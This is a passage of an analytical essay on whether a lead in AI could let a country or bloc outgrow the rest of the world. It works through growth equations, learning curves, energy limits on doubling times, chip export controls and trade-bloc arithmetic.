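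At today's pace of progress, an AI model from six months ago is still useful. But in *AI 2027*, when progress is fastest, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead at this pace might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers who think four times as fast and are much smarter. Davidson conceded that if Chinese AI were that far behind, Germany might well be unable to use it to copy American products fast enough.

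Kokotajlo used the same arithmetic to argue that a small country could defeat a large one. Six months at 100 times the normal speed produces 50 years of progress, so the small country could have weapons from 50 years in the future. On this view, a country with very little industry could overtake the rest of the world if it had a long enough lead in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

However, a country six months behind in AI is still six months behind when research speeds up, even if much more happens in those months. The effect on industry depends on how much the leader can build before the follower has equally good AI. At Binder's doubling times of four to eight months, six months of growth would multiply industry by between 1.7 and 2.8, assuming that robot production begins as soon as the AI is ready. Kokotajlo's argument holds only if AI speeds up physical construction far more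 than Binder's calculations allow, or produces weapons that make the size of each country's industry irrelevant.

### When software progress levels off

Davidson's main hope for the followers is that AI software cannot keep improving this fast forever. Once better algorithms become hard to find, progress in the leading country slows and the others roughly catch up. If industry still has many years of growth ahead, the followers can then use comparable AI to copy machines and expand their own production.

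Kokotajlo doubts that events will happen in this order. He thinks rapid software progress and rapid industrial growth would overlap, so the leader might already own more than half of the world's useful industry by the time others closed a six-month gap in AI. It could then stop trading with the others and outgrow them. Davidson agreed that the leader could do this if it reached that share within about six months of software progress levelling off.

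The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it had the same share of world industry, and industry elsewhere did not grow, American industry would have to triple to reach half of the world total. Tripling takes 1.58 doublings, so doing it within six months would require doubling about every 3.8 months. Davidson finds it hard to know whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon, and thinks it more plausible if very capable AI arrives later, because robotics would have had more time to improve. Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 5% but less than 50% to a much faster path, in which AI designs and builds microscopic self-copying machines in less than three months.

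Existing companies are another obstacle to such speed. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A leader in AI would move fastest with ASML's help, but ASML could demand a large share of the gains or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson thought replacing ASML would still take many months, because its factories took years of its suppliers' output to build and some of its knowledge is kept offline or in people's heads.

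The leader could also make the start gap much longer by interfering with its rivals. Kokotajlo expects that a group that foresaw losing its lead in six months would use its AI to find ways to slow the others down, through political manoeuvres or new weapons. Davidson thought this might be Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If sabotage delayed a rival's AI by years instead of months, having three times the leader's industry would not be enough to offset the delay at a one-year doubling time.

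### Export controls

The United States already limits the spread of AI by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. These export controls help preserve the American lead in computing, but imperfectly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes large smuggling networks that have supplied Chinese companies with restricted Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies can also make up for weaker computing through distillation, which involves asking an American model large numbers of questions and training their own systems on its answers. *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), US agencies have since accused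 six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also attribute China's progress to other factors, including greater efficiency.

The estimated start gap depends partly on how much distillation contributes to China's AI capability. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides that capability into a homegrown part, based on China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggling and espionage. If the American part is large, Chinese companies will struggle to pass the American companies they depend on, and their lag would grow if those companies kept their best models private. If most of the capability is homegrown, tighter controls would gain the United States little time.

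Controls on chips and distillation affect only the AI part of the start gap. Even if they doubled a seven-month US lead to 14 months, the United States would need another five months to offset a threefold Chinese lead in industry, assuming production doubles every year. The controls also would not prevent China from preparing robots and factories. To keep automated production from spreading in the way Davidson expects, governments would also have to restrict sales of AI services, robots and automated machine tools, and persuade allied countries to do the same. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to keep every copy of a physical product away from a rival that wants to take it apart.

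Evidence for Davidson's view would include American AI companies helping foreign manufacturers automate, and Chinese models staying only a few months behind as progress accelerated. Estimates from April to July 2026 fit this fairly well, since the measured lag fell from about eight months to around five, though different testers produced those figures. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if companies began to keep their best systems for their own use and the lag grew with each increase in the speed of research. If the nine-month lag that Ahmed reported as possible appeared, it would slightly support this view. A more direct test would compare how long foreign engineers using slightly older AI take to copy a new AI-designed robot with how long the leader takes to replace it.

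## What changes if growth keeps accelerating?

Growth accelerates when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, a threefold lead stays threefold once both have started. If doubling times keep shrinking, the ratio can change to favour either the country with more industry or the one that started first. Which country gains depends on whether growth speeds up because of the size of a country's own industry, the time since it automated, or know-how that everyone shares.

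### When the larger economy also grows faster

Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world uses this equation for accelerating growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

A country's growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is its current output and k is a constant that is the same for every country. An economy three times as large therefore grows three times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Under this formula, output reaches infinity when t = 1 / (k × Y0), where Y0 is the country's starting output and t is the time since accelerating growth began. The formula can therefore only describe the years before growth runs into physical limits.

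Suppose A and B start on the same day, A with 3 units of industry and B with 1, and A's first doubling takes a year.

| Months since both began | A | B | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 18 | 12 | 1.33 | 9 |
| 21 | 24 | 1.41 | 17 |
| 21.6 | 30 | 1.43 | 21 |

By the time A has grown tenfold, B has grown 1.43-fold, and A is 21 times as large as B. In general, when A has grown by a factor of m, the ratio of A to B is (R − 1) × m + 1, where R is the starting ratio. If A starts 60% larger than B, it is seven times as large by the time it has grown tenfold.

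B also needs a much longer head start. Its first doubling takes three years, and it needs a fourth year to reach 3 units. B must therefore start four of A's first doubling times earlier to be level when A begins, compared with 1.58 under constant growth. For an initial lead of R, the figure is 2 × (R − 1).

The outcome is also more sensitive to the length of the head start. If B starts three years before A, it has 2 units when A begins, and A then pulls away. With a five-year head start, B has 6 units when A begins, and B pulls away. Under constant growth, the ratio between them would have stayed the same in either case.

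### When a fixed lag becomes a growing ratio

In Davidson's equation, every country moves along the same curve, and a smaller country is just at an earlier point on it. The time between them stays fixed while the ratio grows. If the country ahead has been doubling at a steady pace for at least as long as the lag, the ratio between two countries on the same path is

2^(lag / doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
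|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 128 |
| 11 months | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 | 2,048 |

Accelerating growth favours the country that starts first. If growth speeds up with the time since a country automated, regardless of its size, a smaller country that started six months early would keep gaining on a rival with three times as much industry, even after the rival had started. The smaller country would overtake once its industry had been doubling faster than about every 3.8 months for long enough.

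A footnote in the Forethought essay converts a lead in size into a lead in time. At today's growth of 3% a year, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

The figure of 128 is correct only after 14 years of two-year doublings. If growth is still accelerating, it was slower earlier in the lag, so the gap is smaller. On Davidson's curve, the ratio is 1 + g × lag, where g is the leader's current growth rate. When the leader first reaches a two-year doubling time, a 14-year lag gives a ratio of only 5.9. The ratio reaches 128 when the leader is doubling about every four weeks. A six-month lag gives a ratio of five when growth first reaches a monthly doubling, and 64 only if that pace lasts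 for half a year.

### Learning curves

Estimates of yearly doubling assume that technology does not improve. Binder expects this assumption to fail within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better ways to produce things.

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how quickly growth would speed up. These curves relate a product's cost to the total quantity ever made. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other industries.

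| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

From these, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Davidson's equation for countries corresponds to one doubling, the fastest acceleration in this range. The next table shows how a threefold lead changes when growth accelerates more slowly, if each country's growth rate still depends on its own size.

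| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | A/B when A has grown tenfold | A/B when A has grown 1,000-fold | Head start B needs, in A's first doubling times | Years for A's first ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2,001 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 160 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 30 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Growth never speeds up | 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 10 |

The larger country's advantage grows in every accelerating case, but the 21-fold ratio depends on the fastest curve. With the whole-economy figure of three doublings, the required head start is only about a third longer than under constant growth.

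Learning curves may also overstate the acceleration, because they measure costs in money. A factory can cut costs by replacing workers with expensive machines, but in an automated economy that would slow growth. This substitution is largely why the growth rate that Binder calculated from American production data more than halved between 1947 and 2017. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder expects Chinese production methods, which use more labour, to allow somewhat faster growth than American ones, but reports finding no reliable data to test this.

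An automated economy would direct its research at saving capital instead, so the historical decline need not continue. Still, the decline means that nobody has observed the learning curve the argument depends on, which would measure how quickly industry as a whole can copy itself.

### Would better AI learn faster?

A reader of Forethought's research note argued that the learning curve should be steeper for superintelligent AI, which could learn more from each experiment and get more designs right the first time. Davidson thought a one-time advantage was more likely. If the AI learned ten times as much from each robot, industry might reach monthly doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and then continue along the same curve. A permanently steeper curve would mean the AI's advantage over human engineers kept growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, and Davidson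 saw no reason to expect that. The reader replied that the advantage does keep growing when people reach the limit of what they can design and the AI does not. Davidson accepted that this was possible.

Even a one-time advantage could determine which country ends up ahead if only one of them had it. If B learned ten times as much from each machine, it would learn as though it had 10 units of industry against A's 3. On the fastest curve, B would catch up before A had grown by a third. With three doublings per doubling of the growth rate, B would catch up after A had grown a little more than fourfold, provided A still lacked equally good AI.

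### Who learns from whom

Davidson's equation implies that the larger country is already growing faster when automation begins. That is doubtful, because American industry is not growing several times as fast as British industry. Companies in both countries use similar machines and learn from each other. *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, a paper on growth theory, cites earlier work finding that growth models cannot easily explain how countries develop unless they include knowledge crossing borders.

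The test is fairer if both countries begin with the same know-how. Suppose each starts with the experience of all 4 units of industry the two have built so far, so that both would initially double in a year. After that, each learns only from what it makes itself, on the fastest learning curve. If they start growing at the same time, A still pulls ahead, because it makes more and so learns more. But by the time A has grown tenfold, B has grown 3.5-fold, and A's industry is 8.6 times B's instead of 21 times.

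In this version, acceleration makes a head start more valuable. B needs to start only about 12 months before A to end up level with it, compared with 19 months under constant growth. When A begins, B still has less industry (2.2 units against 3), but its extra experience lets it grow 30% faster. If it takes three doublings to double the growth rate, B needs a head start of about 16 months. The longest estimate of America's lead in AI is 14 months, which would be too short under constant growth but could be enough on the fastest learning curve, if nothing else delayed American automation.

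In a discussion of the Forethought essay, Davidson argues for the larger base. A doubling adds as much industry as there was before, so a side with more capital learns more in its next doubling than the smaller side has ever learned. It then has both more capital and better technology. Davidson adds two qualifications that favour the early starter. Smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and a country that has gone through several doublings can use the results of each to design the next. A rival that builds the same number of machines in a single doubling has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

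Davidson also sketches a fuller model that includes both advantages. The rate at which technology improves is proportional to

(K^a × C^b)^λ

where K is the physical capital a country produces, C is its cognitive labour, and a and b are weights that add up to 1. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how far running many experiments at once can speed up research. A further term slows progress as ideas get harder to find. Suppose China produces three times as much capital, while the United States has nine times as much cognitive labour, in line with Parrack's estimate of their computing capacity. If they start with equal technology, American technology improves faster when b is greater than one-third. If learning depends mainly on building and testing machines, so that b is lower, Chinese technology improves faster. Nobody has measured b for an automated economy.

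If instead every country can use every discovery, both countries grow at the same accelerating rate and the ratio stays at three. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* represents partial sharing by adding a strong wind to its analogy of two accelerating cars. The wind supplies 90% of both cars' acceleration, so the distance between them grows slightly but the time between them shrinks a lot. Widely shared technology therefore makes an early start less valuable but leaves the industrial lead almost unchanged.

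### How fast could industry eventually double?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in Forethought's research note that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days. They assume an initial doubling time of one year and a billionfold increase in the number of humanoid robots, the most they think the Earth could support. The doubling time then falls to a few days on the slowest learning curve in their range, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the fastest.

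The last result shows that these curves cannot hold indefinitely. For industry as a whole, a 1,000-fold increase is a more realistic limit than a billionfold one. That increase would shorten a one-year doubling time to about three months on the slowest curve, five weeks on the middle one and nine hours on the fastest. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow the rest.

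Davidson and Hadshar also cite animals as evidence. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains, so fairly complex things can copy themselves quickly. In their note for Forethought, they called days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, just as the speed of a cheetah doesn't limit the speed of a vehicle. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but pointed out that the true limit could also be slower, because fruit flies can't do industrial work such as building a steelworks.

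Smaller machines should copy themselves faster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a factory made of nested cubes, in which small cubes assemble parts for larger ones. The time the factory needs to make its own mass in products is proportional to the cube root of that mass, so a factory 1,000 times lighter would need a tenth of the time.

Another reader objected that solar panels take one to four years to produce as much energy as it took to make them, so a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself in less than a year. Someone replied that duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, doubles within days. That shows a plant can grow faster, but not that an industry that needs high-voltage power at night can.

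### The energy limit on speed

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how quickly a power system could generate as much energy as was used to build it. With present methods, a power industry built from ordinary solar farms would take 1.6 years, which is too slow for an economy that doubles every few months. But most of the material in today's panels is there to make them last for decades, and in such an economy a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its replacements.

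Binder therefore designs a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples, with two layers of perovskite (a light-absorbing crystal) half a micrometre thick. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry power 1,000 kilometres. The system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days if making the materials takes as much energy as it does in industry today, or in three or four days if it takes only the thermodynamic minimum.

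Factories need energy to build too, and in a fast-growing economy they have had little time to repay it. If g is the growth rate per day, the limit satisfies

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The 10.4 is the number of days the system takes to produce as much energy as was used directly in making it. The second term is the energy used to build the factories, which matters more the faster the economy grows. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time it takes to make materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. For four designs, with and without storage and long-distance lines, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every supply-chain step includes 12 days of transport and waiting.

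These figures apply only to how fast energy production can grow. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but robots, vehicles and computer chips need much longer supply chains and could grow more slowly. The design also depends on technology that nobody has used at scale, and Binder worked out its details with Claude's help. The design is good evidence that energy does not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but much weaker evidence that an economy could actually grow that fast.

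Tiny machines might still face the limit. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or send it over long distances. Binder argues that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and moved it across a country would require much the same energy as ordinary machines. If it did everything locally, energy production might double in several days.

One of Forethought's readers noted that a new mine takes more than a decade to explore, almost two years to plan and license, and 2.6 years to build. Davidson answered that a three-year delay does not mean a three-year doubling time, since a country whose robots double every year could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the previous one. Planning ahead would be enough at yearly doubling. At monthly doubling, the economy would double 36 times during a three-year delay, so construction times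 must shrink along with doubling times or growth will stop accelerating.

Industry also has less room left to grow by the time its growth is fast. If it starts at one doubling a year and its growth rate doubles every three doublings, it reaches monthly doubling after almost 11 doublings, about when energy would limit further expansion on Earth. A six-month lag is therefore unlikely to produce the 64-fold gap that six months of monthly doubling would create. If two countries with equal industry start six months apart and share nothing, then once the leader has grown 1,000-fold, its industry is about 3 times as large as the follower's on the slowest learning curve, 8 times on the middle one and 250 times on the fastest.

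### Why a bloc can outgrow a country

The analysis so far assumes that each country learns alone. Davidson points out in the Forethought essay that countries which trade extensively behave more like one economy, so the larger trading bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. America produces about a quarter of world output. If it didn't trade with the rest of the world while the other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be three times as large as America's, the same ratio as between A and B. By Davidson's equation, America's share of world output would fall from 25% to less than 5% by the time the rest had grown tenfold.

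The United States also could not easily gain a majority of world output through trade. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version argues that a country has little bargaining power if its share of output would become negligible outside the bloc. The natural deal would leave everyone's share unchanged. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

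If the rest of the world splits into rival blocs, a country would only need to be larger than the largest of them, which could take much less than half of world output. If everyone else unites, it would need more than half, and a bare majority may be too little. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc with 51% of output would have to grow about 2,400-fold before it produced 99%, which is probably more than the Earth has room for. A bloc with 60% would have to grow about 200-fold. If the growth rate doubled only once every three doublings of output, the 60% bloc would still have just 94% of output after growing 1,000-fold.

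Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output also grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of the world total. With the same relative growth, China would produce two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and its share never came close to half, so its history does not show that an industrial lead can give one country most of the world's output.

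The measure of size also matters here. The last column shows how many more doublings than the rest of the world each country would need to reach half of the world total.

| Measure | Country | Share of world total | Extra doublings to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | United States | 25% | 1.6 |
| GDP | China | 20% | 2.0 |
| Manufacturing, value added | United States | 17% | 2.3 |
| Manufacturing, value added | China | 29% | 1.3 |
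| Manufacturing, gross output | United States | 12% | 2.9 |
| Manufacturing, gross output | China | 35% | 0.9 |

The United States is closer than China to producing half of world GDP, but China is much closer to producing half of the world's manufacturing output, which better represents the industry that would compound. The choice of measure also matters for alliances. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP. In manufacturing, however, China's gross output exceeds that of the next nine countries combined. An American-led bloc would therefore need either many members or a large lead in AI to gain from accelerating growth.

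### Could a leader afford to stop trading?

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines and materials from many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild those industries at home. Davidson considers this objection in the Forethought essay and imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and could then outgrow the rest. It might not have to carry out a threat to stop trading, because others could accept a trade deal that let it keep growing faster. It could also reduce trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

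The length of the setback would depend on when the break came. A country that lost two-thirds of its output would need 1.58 doublings to recover, which would take 19 months at yearly doubling and less than two weeks at weekly doubling. Davidson suggests that a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting for economic dominance. But if growth depended on current output, as in Davidson's equation, the smaller economy would also grow more slowly. With an initial doubling time of one year, recovery would then take four years. The 19-month estimate is more plausible if the country keeps its know-how and loses only its suppliers.

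The weaker assumption is that everyone loses the same share of output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and a break cuts its output to a third, while the others, who can still trade with one another, lose only half. Both sides then have 20% of the original total, and the leader's advantage is gone. Such uneven losses seem likely, because a bloc can replace missing suppliers more easily than a single country can. Gradual separation avoids much of the problem but gives the others time to learn from the leader and prepare.

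An alliance that outgrew the world might also split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that a single country has a government to prevent a split. The objection therefore applies more strongly to an American-led alliance than to China acting alone.

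Outgrowing the world would not necessarily mean controlling it. In an exchange posted under the Forethought essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the essay should have addressed this, but argued that such a large economic lead would probably give the leader enough of a technological advantage to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. The leader would have to turn its extra industry into working defences or weapons, and a ratio of outputs does not measure its ability to do that.
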